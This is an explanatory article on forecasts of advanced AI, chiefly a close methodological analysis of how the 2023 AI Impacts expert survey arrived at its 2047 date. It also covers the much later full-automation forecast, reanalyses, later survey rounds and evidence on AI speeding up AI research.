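Anthropic found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is compatible with Claude leading 26 percent of the work. Even if that 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work would be only 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude would have to lead 50 percent of the work to double the pace this way. Claude presumably also speeds up tasks it doesn't lead, but waiting for experiments would offset some of that gain.

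Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's recent history into stages. Staff copied short pieces of code from chatbots until 2025, when coding agents began to write and edit whole files. But eight times as many lines of code need not mean eight times as many discoveries. Workers can also misjudge how much AI helps them. When Joel Becker and colleagues tested this in 2025, they found that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source programmers. Those tools are now out of date, but the result is a good reason not to rely on workers' own estimates.

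OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

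The spending figures come from a chart in the same announcement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Spending rose steeply in late July, and Willison guesses that staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find it at least somewhat useful, but spending doesn't measure how much research it produces. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's researchers are using far more AI without the models getting much better at the work that matters most to the self-improvement loop.

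### Forecasts of an acceleration

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI might take over more of the research. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, a September 2026 paper by 22 researchers mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically.

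In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a small survey about whether AI progress would speed up. They asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting other events, how likely AI was to make as much progress in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress included better algorithms and more computing. The median specialist put the chance at 20 percent and the median superforecaster at 8 percent.

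In the simple equation with λ at 1, efficiency has to double about eight times before growth is three times as fast if r is 1.25, and about 24 times if r is 1.07. A threefold acceleration before 2029 would therefore probably need a high r, a large jump in research effort when AI takes over the research, or much more computing. Both groups thought a sharp acceleration in computing unlikely.

Participants also gave forecasts for a scenario in which AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the specialists' barely moved, to 20.5 percent. Specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not only if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. The exact percentages mean little, because there were only 18 participants and only one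 was a specialist with a doctorate in computer science. But the answers suggest that evidence from month-long projects would bring the two groups closer together. Participants expected results on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take people about a day, to be much less informative, because many of them already thought that AI would master it by 2027.

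## How the 2023 survey arrived at 2047

The 2047 forecast combines answers from 1,714 researchers, most of whom had no special experience of forecasting. Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve of probability over time, then averaged the curves. The average reached 50 percent in 2047, which isn't the date that a typical respondent gave.

### Who took part

Grace and colleagues wanted the views of working AI researchers in general, not just a panel of well-known names. They collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They then emailed everyone whose address they could find.

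| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected | About 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Reached the end | 2,650 |
| Gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence | 1,714 |

The 2,778 respondents were 15 percent of the people with working addresses. Anyone who had co-authored a suitable paper could take part, so not all respondents were senior scientists. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

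Only 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents answered this question, mostly because Grace and colleagues gave different questions to randomly chosen groups to keep the survey short. A smaller group answered a similar question about occupations, which produced a much later date.

The survey team started a pilot on 11 October 2023, offering $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered everyone the money, including the unpaid group. They invited the remaining researchers on 15 October, sent several reminders and closed the survey on 24 October.

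The preprint came out in January 2024 and the version in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025. Both give 2047, so an article that cites the 2025 paper is still reporting what respondents thought in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### The question

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reproduces the question, which defined the milestone as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore "aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a jury member. The next instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption." They also had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

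A single task that machines can't do, or can do only at a higher cost than people, is therefore enough to delay the date. The word "unaided" also excludes software that helps a radiologist read scans but can't read them on its own.

Some of the wording is ambiguous. "Human workers" could mean ordinary workers or the best ones, and a respondent who pictured ordinary workers might give an earlier date. The jury example excludes work that people want humans to do simply because they are human, but it is unclear whether this covers the work of a priest, a therapist or a concert pianist.

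The forecast is conditional on science continuing normally. Suppose a respondent gives a 50 percent chance by 2047 under that condition, but also thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a war or other disaster that would prevent it. Her overall probability is 0.9 × 50, or 45 percent, but the survey would record 50 percent. The survey didn't specify whether an international ban on advanced AI would count as a "major negative disruption".

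### From three answers to a curve

Each respondent gave three points on a probability curve. Half of them estimated the number of years until the chance of the event reached 10, 50 and 90 percent (the fixed-probabilities version). The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version). The two versions produced noticeably different dates, and the 2047 figure combines them.

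A few people gave probabilities that fell over time, which is impossible in a cumulative forecast. Others gave three numbers that added up to 100, such as 20, 30 and 50, which could be a valid forecast or could mean that they had divided 100 percent between three periods. Grace and colleagues removed such an answer only if the same person had given falling probabilities elsewhere. They also removed answers that were incomplete or had no usable numbers. Across all the survey's milestone questions, these exclusions came to about 1,360 of 17,793 answers, or nearly 8 percent.

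Grace and colleagues corrected other answers instead of removing them. When the question asked for a number of years and someone wrote "2033", they changed it to 10. They replaced "never" or "infinity" with 100 million years. Choices like these can move the result a little. They note in the preprint that small changes to their code and data cleaning had shifted the 2022 survey's result from 2059 to 2060, so a one-year difference between surveys means very little.

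They then needed to fill in the years between and beyond each person's three points. For this they used a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. If t is the number of years after the survey, the probability that the event has happened by then is

F(t) = 1 ÷ (Γ(k) × θ^k) × ∫ x^(k − 1) × e^(−x ÷ θ) dx, with x running from 0 to t.

- k sets the shape. A low k gives a curve that starts rising at once, and a high k gives one that stays near zero for a while first.
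- θ (theta) stretches or compresses the curve in time. Doubling θ doubles every date.
- Γ(k) is a constant that depends on k and makes the curve level off at exactly 100 percent.

Fitting means finding the k and θ that bring the curve as close as possible to the person's three points. When k is 2, the formula simplifies to

F(t) = 1 − (1 + t ÷ θ) × e^(−t ÷ θ).

For example, an invented respondent might put the chance at 10 percent after 6 years, 50 percent after 20 and 90 percent after 47. With k at 2 and θ at 12, the curve gives 9, 50 and 90 percent at those dates, which closely matches her answers. It also gives a 59 percent chance by 2047, an estimate she never made herself.

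A gamma curve suits this sort of forecast in some ways. It gives no probability to dates before the survey, never falls, and has a long tail of late dates. But it has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't match every set of three points. If another respondent answers 5, 20 and 100 years, the gamma curve through the first two points reaches 90 percent after a little over 50 years rather than 100, so any gamma curve must miss at least one of the three answers.

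Every gamma curve also approaches 100 percent, so none can exactly represent someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that machines will never do every task better and more cheaply. That person's curve should level off at 80 percent. Grace and colleagues found that their results hardly depended on the figure they used for "never". Someone who answers "never" throughout has a curve that is practically at zero in 2047, whether "never" means 10 million years or 100 million.

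### From 1,714 curves to one year

To combine the curves, Grace and colleagues took the average probability in each year:

average F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) ÷ n,

where n is the number of respondents. The average reached 10 percent in 2027 and 50 percent in 2047. It is the probability you would get by choosing a respondent at random and then choosing a year at random according to her curve.

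Averaging probabilities is much more sensible here than averaging dates. If one of the 1,714 respondents answered "never", that answer would add about 58,000 years to the average of the 50 percent years. In an average of probabilities, the same answer counts as zero for 2047 and lowers the result by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

But the average curve can reach 50 percent in a different year from the middle respondent's curve. Suppose there are only three respondents, whose curves include these values.

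| Respondent | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2047 | By 2060 | Own 50 percent year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 2031 |
| Ben | 8% | 30% | 45% | 66% | 2050 |
| Chloe | 1% | 10% | 15% | 27% | 2085 |
| Average of the curves | 18% | 40% | 50% | 63% | 2047 |

By 2047 the three respondents' probabilities are 90, 45 and 15 percent, which average 50, so the combined forecast is 2047. Ben, the middle respondent, gives only a 45 percent chance by then and doesn't reach 50 percent until 2050. Averaging the years in which each respondent reaches 50 percent would give 2055 from the same opinions.

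The median expert's date could also be earlier than 2047. If three respondents gave probabilities of 85, 55 and 10 percent by 2047, the average would still be 50 percent, but the middle respondent would have reached 50 percent before 2047. The 2047 figure is the median of an averaged distribution, so it doesn't show on its own whether the median expert's date was earlier or later.

The 10 percent year is even easier to misread. In the table, the average for 2030 is 18 percent, but two of the three respondents give 8 percent or less. Likewise, the survey's average of 10 percent by 2027 doesn't mean that a typical researcher saw a 10 percent chance of such machines within about four years. The average would have been the same if a tenth of the respondents had been certain the machines would arrive by then and everyone else had ruled it out.

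The average therefore combines each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. That disagreement was large, possibly larger than respondents realised. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing, only 10 percent answered "a lot".

The published graph of the average has a narrow band around it, which marks a 95 percent confidence interval. This interval shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion, not how certain researchers were about the date. Grace and colleagues explain that the band was narrower than in 2022 because more people had answered, and that their predictions had not converged.

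### Whether the respondents were typical

The most obvious worry is that 85 percent of the people with working addresses didn't respond. If the 1,714 people who answered were a random sample, their average probability for 2047 would probably be within about 2.4 points of the true average for everyone invited. But a large sample doesn't correct for non-respondents who think differently. If non-respondents would have given an average of 40 percent, the true average would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40, or 41.5 percent, instead of 50.

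Katja Grace (2025), who has led the survey since 2016, replied to this and other criticisms in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*. She argues that a 15 percent response rate is normal or even high for a survey of this kind. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, but suggested a rate of around 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A similar recent survey of AI researchers, by O'Donovan and colleagues, had a response rate of 4 percent. These comparisons are good evidence that the survey wasn't unusually badly run, but they don't show that nonrespondents agreed with those who answered.

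To investigate that, Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents, using public information about their careers. People in industry were the most underrepresented. According to the journal version, they were 61 percent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, while according to the preprint, they were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average person. Either way, their response rate was about 9 or 10 percent. Women, people with at least 1,000 citations and people in Asia also responded less often than average.

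Differences in response rates affect the forecast only if the groups also disagree about timing. Asia is the clearest case. Respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others, so Grace notes that a perfectly representative survey would have given an earlier date. The effect is probably small. About 39 percent of the respondents whose region is known had studied in Asia. If they were 84 percent as likely as average to respond, a representative sample would have included about 46 percent, and correcting for this would bring the date forward by roughly a year at most.

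Most other characteristics had no statistically significant connection with the forecasts, but for some of them this is weak evidence that no connection exists. The comparison by number of citations used four groups of 53 to 63 people. If individual answers for 2047 typically varied by about 30 points, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate gap between researchers with many citations and those with few.

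The choice of venues seems to have mattered less. The 50 percent year differed by only about three months between researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences used in 2022, and those who had published only at the four new venues.

### Interest in the topic, money and the leading laboratories

People with strong opinions about advanced AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. To limit this, Grace and colleagues described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". Recipients could still follow links to earlier surveys or recognise the organisers' names, and Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to take part. She argues there were too few of them to matter much. Only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had given a lot of thought to when such machines would arrive.

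That figure allows a rough check on the 2047 forecast. Suppose the same share of the 1,714 had thought about it a great deal, and every one of them gave a 100 percent chance by 2047. Removing them would lower the average from 50 to about 46 percent. If they had all given zero, removing them would raise it to about 54. The average curve rises by about 2 points a year between 2027 and 2047, so even these extreme cases would move the date by only a few years. This supports Grace's view that a small group of enthusiasts didn't produce the result.

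Her own strongest check is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median estimate of 5 percent for the risk of human extinction or something similar, the same as respondents overall. This is reassuring about the extinction estimate but doesn't directly test the 2047 date. A small group giving extreme answers also can't move a median far, but it can have more effect on the average of probabilities that produced the 2047 figure.

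Some people may also have declined because of their opinions. In the 2024 survey, Grace gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them wanted to prevent effects they expected from this sort of research. She thinks such objections might account for about 10 percent of non-respondents, though she doubts the share is that high. If it were, and those people would have answered 20 points lower than everyone else, the average for all invitees would be about 48 percent instead of 50. Her conclusion that the effect is small seems right, as long as the other non-respondents resemble the respondents.

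There is little room for bias from people giving up halfway, because 95 percent of those who started answering reached the end, and on average 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 answered nothing. Some of them may have left because they disliked it, but they could see only the first three pages without answering.

The survey took a median of 16 minutes, so the $50 payment was generous, at nearly $190 an hour. It probably reduced the bias towards enthusiasts by giving people with no interest in the subject a reason to answer. But $50 means more to a student than to a well-paid engineer, which might partly explain why industry researchers and highly cited researchers took part less often.

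Another criticism is that the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, might have wanted alarming results, because both also support work on risks from AI. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias while trying to introduce it. A better safeguard is that the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the anonymised answers, so sceptics can repeat the calculation.

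The survey is least informative about people at the leading AI companies. Grace and colleagues compared industry with academia, but "industry" includes both OpenAI and a bank's research department, and they didn't report separate results for the leading laboratories. They invited only people who had published at the six venues in 2022, so they may also have missed researchers who work on unpublished models. In interviews by Field and colleagues, staff at the leading companies generally saw a clearer path to automated AI research than university researchers did, so company staff might well have given earlier dates in the survey.

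Including more of them would hardly have changed the average, because they are a small part of the field. If another 100 respondents had all given a 90 percent chance by 2047, the average would have risen from 50 to just over 52 percent. Someone who thinks these researchers know much more than their colleagues would need to look at their forecasts separately. Giving every published author the same weight is a reasonable way to find out what the field thinks, but it isn't designed to pick out the best-informed researchers.

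None of the checks can rule out a difference between respondents and non-respondents that doesn't show up in public records. Researchers who were too busy building new systems to answer might have expected faster progress, while those who considered long-range forecasts a waste of time might have expected slower. These groups could cancel out, or one could be much larger. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see how much difference it makes. If many more of them responded and their dates were still close to 2047, it would be much harder to argue that the missing 85 percent held very different views.

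## Why other questions, methods and surveys give other years

The 2023 survey produced several dates for roughly the same achievement, ranging from 2040 to 2116. Grace and colleagues got 2047 by asking about tasks, putting the question in two forms and averaging the respondents' probability curves. Changing any of these choices, repeating the survey a year later or asking different people can move the date by years or decades.

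### All occupations instead of all tasks

A group of 774 respondents answered a question about the full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of the one about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace and colleagues define FAOL as the point when "for any occupation, machines could be built" that do the work unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were again asked to consider feasibility, not adoption. On their average curve, the probability of FAOL reached 10 percent in 2037 and 50 percent in 2116, 69 years after the 50 percent year for HLMI.

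This is odd because, if anything, FAOL should come first. A nurse's job consists of tasks such as giving injections, updating records, calming frightened patients and deciding what to do next. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and so they can do the job. The reverse doesn't hold, because some tasks, such as bringing up one's own children, aren't part of any occupation. The chance of FAOL by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar views.

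The gap appears in the raw answers, before anyone fits a curve to them. Half of each group gave probabilities for fixed dates, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists their answers.

| Years after the survey | HLMI, average | FAOL, average | HLMI, median | FAOL, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.3% | 6.0% | 10% | 0% |
| 20 | 34.7% | 12.3% | 30% | 2% |
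| 40 | 54.6% | Not asked | 50% | Not asked |
| 50 | Not asked | 24.7% | Not asked | 10% |

At 10 and 20 years, the average probability of HLMI is about three times that of FAOL.

The year 2116 is much less reliable than the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. People who gave probabilities for fixed dates gave none for any year after 2073, when their average was only 25 percent. Their later probabilities come entirely from the gamma curves. Suppose one of them gave the median answers of 0, 2 and 10 percent. A gamma curve with k at 2 and θ at 94 matches all three to within about half a percentage point, and it reaches 50 percent after 158 years, in 2181. The other half of the group named years, and their median answer for a 50 percent chance was 70 years, or 2093. The survey is good evidence that researchers thought FAOL much less likely than HLMI in the coming decades, but it can't date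 FAOL to within ten or twenty years.

### What might explain the gap

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. In the preprint, they suggest that respondents may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, been influenced by the preceding questions, expected a disaster to interrupt science, or misread the question as one about adoption.

Other survey answers count against the idea that the date for occupations is later because people pictured them as partly physical, unlike tasks, and expected slow progress in robotics. Just before the FAOL question, respondents named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Computer and mathematical jobs came up most often, with 91 mentions, followed by science with 77, healthcare practitioners with 56, management with 49, and arts, entertainment and sports with 39. None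 of these groups includes plumbers or electricians. Some researchers may have favored their own profession, but most evidently didn't think that manual work would be the last obstacle. Respondents asked about single tasks also expected a machine to be able to install the wiring in a new house by about 2040.

The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. The FAOL group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they expected to be automated late and, according to the journal version, estimated a date for it. Someone who had just answered 2100 for mathematicians could hardly then say that every occupation would be automatable by 2060.

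The HLMI question had no such prompt to think about the hardest task, and respondents may not have done so on their own. The average forecast for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, reached 50 percent after 27 years. That is three years later than the forecast for "every task", even though "every task" ought to include solving such a problem. One could argue that machines don't need to solve these problems because human workers hardly ever do, but the order of the dates still suggests that people asked about "every task" weren't thinking of the hardest ones.

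The wording about disasters can't explain much of the gap. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so FAOL forecasts should be lower if people expected a disruption. But for this to explain the whole gap, the average researcher would have to expect about a two-thirds chance (1 − 6.0 ÷ 18.3) of a disaster big enough to derail science by 2033. Respondents would also have to notice that the FAOL question lacked this instruction, though most of them had never seen the HLMI question.

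It is more plausible that respondents misread FAOL as adoption, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a description of an economy without human workers. In a review of AI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", although the question told respondents to ignore adoption. If specialists can make this mistake, researchers hurrying through a survey could make it too, and it could easily add decades to the date.

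Respondents may also have understood "task" more narrowly than Grace and colleagues intended. The survey's examples included folding laundry, transcribing speech and assembling LEGO from instructions, and respondents gave 33 of the 39 examples at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. With these examples in mind, someone might read "every task" as every short, clearly described assignment, which would exclude running a hospital. The journal version leaves out the suggestions about physical work and adoption, but says that participants may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than one would expect.

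The best explanation seems to be that respondents read "task" narrowly and were prompted to think of a hard occupation, perhaps along with some confusion about adoption. If so, the 2047 forecast is for something easier than the definition of HLMI literally requires. AI Impacts could test this by giving half of a future FAOL group the FAOL question without the questions that precede it, and by asking some people about both tasks and occupations.

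### Asking for a year or a probability

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by a question's wording rather than its content. The two forms of the HLMI question produced a clear one. Among people who named the years for given probabilities, the average curve reached 50 percent after 17 years, in 2040. Among people who gave the probabilities for given years, it took 34 years, until 2057. Grace and colleagues weighted the two forms equally to get the combined figure of 24 years.

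Adamczewski's figures show the same effect without any curves. When people named years, their median answers were 5 years for a 10 percent chance and 20 years for a 50 percent chance. Both waits doubled when people gave probabilities instead, with median answers of 10 percent for 10 years ahead and 50 percent for 40 years ahead.

The effect isn't limited to distant or vaguely defined events. For the job of retail salesperson, the median person who gave a probability for 2043 said 50 percent. Among those who instead named the year when the probability would reach 50 percent, about 85 percent chose 2043 or earlier. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022, so it is very unlikely to be a fluke.

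Nobody knows which form of the question is more accurate. People asked for a year may start from the near future and adjust too little. People shown 10, 20 and 40 years may take those numbers as a hint about which dates are reasonable. (The 40 should have been 50, as in the other questions, but Grace and colleagues kept a mistake from an earlier round so that the results would be comparable.) A researcher with a settled view would give the same curve either way, so the effect suggests that many respondents made up their forecasts on the spot.

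Müller and Bostrom reported years for fixed probabilities, so their dates of 2040 to 2050 are better compared with the 2023 survey's 2040 than with its 2047. But the difference between the two question forms is too small to explain why forecasts became so much earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the form that produced later dates gave 2057 in the 2023 survey, while the two forms combined had given 2060 in the 2022 survey.

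Wording can have far larger effects on less familiar questions. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other unlikely events as examples. A factor of two in a date is modest by comparison. Grace and colleagues think their respondents' expertise may make them somewhat less susceptible to wording effects.

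The journal version also estimates a date indirectly. Grace and colleagues asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same speed. For example, if an area covered a fifth of the distance in five years, the remaining four fifths would take another 20. The median result was 19 years, or 2042.

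This is close to the 24 years that people gave when asked directly, but it is an estimate for a typical area, not for all of them. Machines can't do every task until they can do those in the slowest area, so the date for all areas should be later. The calculation also assumes constant speed, but 60 percent of respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, compared with 17 percent who said the first half. The first problem tends to make the estimate too early and the second tends to make it too late, and it is hard to say which error is larger.

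### Different arithmetic with the same answers

In 2024, Tom Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 survey answers to find out how much the results depended on the analysis. He made four changes to the analysis and said how confident he was that each was an improvement.

| Original analysis | Adamczewski's version | Effect | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts show a random selection of individual curves | Charts show the range covered by the middle half of the curves | High, on how people understand the results | Very high |
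| Tasks and occupations kept separate | Tasks and occupations combined | High, on how people understand the results | Moderate |
| Mean of the probabilities in each year | Median of the probabilities in each year | High, on the numbers | Very low |
| Gamma curves | Flexible curves that match all three answers | Minimal, on the numbers | High |

His preferred curve gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. When he recalculates using the original method, he gets quite different dates.

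| Method | 20 percent | 50 percent | 80 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks and occupations combined, median, flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |
| HLMI only, mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |

Taking the median of the forecasts, rather than the mean, makes the combined forecast look more certain. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0, 1, 5, 30 and 90 percent for 2050. The mean is 25 percent, because one high answer raises it, but the median is 5. For 2150 they give 10, 70, 95, 100 and 100 percent. The mean is 75 percent, because one low answer lowers it, but the median is 95. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises more steeply and ends higher than the mean curve. Adamczewski found this pattern for HLMI, FAOL and all four specific occupations.

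The effect is especially strong for FAOL because opinions were divided. For 2040 and 2060, most people's curves give very low probabilities and a few give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, one large group is near zero and another is near 100 percent. A mean of around 40 percent would match hardly anyone's estimate, but a median can change a lot when a few people move from one group to the other.

Adamczewski chose the median mainly for convenience. Taking the median probability in each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, whereas the two corresponding means give very different results. He also calls the mean of probabilities a reasonable choice.

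He also considered a method that gives more weight to very confident forecasts. It converts each probability p into odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root for n forecasts, and converts the result back into a probability. If one person says 10 percent and another says 1 percent, the ordinary mean is 5.5 percent and this method gives 3.2 percent. If the second person says 0.1 percent instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05 percent, but this method gives 1.0 percent.

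Using odds makes sense if someone who says 0.1 percent knows more than someone who says 1 percent. If the first person is only overconfident, the method gives them too much influence. It also fails when anyone says exactly 0 or 100 percent, as many respondents did, because a single 0 makes the combined forecast 0. Replacing extreme answers with milder ones avoids this problem. Adamczewski found that the odds method roughly reproduces the published curves if one first raises every probability below 10 percent to 10 and lowers every probability above 90 percent to 90. He considers this a very severe correction, since the survey asked for the years at which people's probabilities reached 10 and 90 percent.

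The choice of curve mattered very little, although some of the gamma curves fit very badly. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance within 150 years, but her fitted curve gave 99.98 percent. Adamczewski's informal estimate is that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor, partly because the fitting procedure gave the difference between 90 and 95 percent no more weight than the difference between 50 and 55. His own flexible curves, which are proprietary, go through all three points exactly. Using them barely changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

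Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 therefore comes from combining tasks with occupations. Using the median for HLMI alone would give a date between 2043 and 2063, the median 50 percent dates from the two forms of the question. Adding the occupation answers accounts for at least the ten years from 2063 to 2073.

Adamczewski combines them because the two questions describe nearly the same event, and people who report only one usually pick the earlier date. He looked at 20 articles that cited the preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it supports his complaint that the later date mostly goes unreported.

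The combined date of 2073 can mislead, though. If the FAOL group was thinking about adoption, 2073 mixes forecasts of two different events and describes neither. Even if both groups had the same event in mind, a date in between hides how much the question's wording affects the answers. Reporting both 2047 and 2116, and explaining that nobody understands the gap, is more informative, although harder to fit into a headline.

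His change to the charts is the easiest to accept. The middle half of the combined forecasts runs from 1 to 60 percent for 2048 and from 25 to 100 percent for 2103, much wider than the confidence bands on the published charts. For a one-sentence summary, he recommends saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

His recalculated date for FAOL is 2110, six years earlier than the published 2116. He doesn't explain the difference, but he wrote new code because the original analysis required running a series of programs by hand in an undocumented order. Small differences in data cleaning could easily move the date by six years. The FAOL curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year between 2051 and 2110, so a change of three points or less in the average probability would be enough. The HLMI curve is much steeper around 2047, which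 may be why his HLMI date matches the published one.

### Four rounds of the survey

AI Impacts has asked about HLMI and FAOL four times. It first published the 2022 date for HLMI as 2059, not 2060.

| Round | HLMI, 50 percent year | Years away | FAOL, 50 percent year | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 years |
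| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 years |

AI Impacts published the results of the latest round only in September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates in the table come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in 2023 at the same six venues as before. It received 2,052 responses (10 percent) and kept 1,580 after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues.

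The HLMI date changed most between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released. The change was probably not a sampling accident. The journal version reports that, among people who named years for fixed probabilities, a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0001). Adding four venues in 2023 doesn't explain the change either, since researchers from the old and new venues gave almost the same date.

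Forecasts for single tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had earlier dates in 2023 and 11 had later ones, and the average change was one year. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates had little room to move by 13 years. But compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks with comparable forecasts had moved later, even though the date for HLMI, when machines could do every task, had moved earlier. Respondents may be basing their HLMI dates more on a general impression of how fast the field is moving, since they don't seem to work them out from the tasks HLMI includes.

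The FAOL date has moved far more, first 26 years later and then 48 years earlier. Fewer people answered this question, with 97 responses in 2016 and 202 in 2022, and the curve is so flat that small changes in opinion move the date by many years. If individual answers varied by about 35 percentage points, the average of 202 answers would be uncertain by nearly 5 points either way, or about ten years on a curve that rises half a point a year. The 2016 date is also 2138 in the preprint of the paper but 2136 in the journal version.

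A change in the analysis could also explain part of the latest fall, from 2116 to 2098. Adamczewski wrote in 2024 that AI Impacts planned to use his code for future rounds. If AI Impacts did so, 2098 should be compared with his estimate of 2110, and the fall is 12 years instead of 18.

All three revisions of the HLMI date so far have moved it earlier. A group of ideal forecasters couldn't predict the direction of its next revision, because its forecast would already reflect anything it expected to learn. Three revisions, one of them by only a year, are too few to show that AI researchers fall short of this ideal. But anyone confident that the next survey will give a date earlier than 2042 has a reason to use an earlier date now.

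### Other forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their AGI forecasts from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The superforecasters' median matches the AI Impacts figure by coincidence, since the event, the respondents and the form of the question were all different.

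The panel's definition of AGI has two conditions:

- A commercially available AI system can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

This is easier than HLMI in most respects. A system could count as AGI even if it failed at every physical task and at a tenth of the mental tasks in each job, and cost more than people. A footnote to the results gives a different definition, in which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That raises the human standard and leaves out the cost, so a reader who sees only the footnote will misunderstand the forecast.

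The experts' 50 percent chance of AGI by 2050 was also conditional. They first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80 percent. They then estimated the year, assuming that this would happen. Their overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore about 0.8 × 50, or 40 percent. An overall chance of 50 percent requires a conditional chance of 62.5 percent, which is halfway between the 50 percent they gave for 2050 and the 75 percent they gave for 2065, so the date would be around 2057. Both results are approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly.

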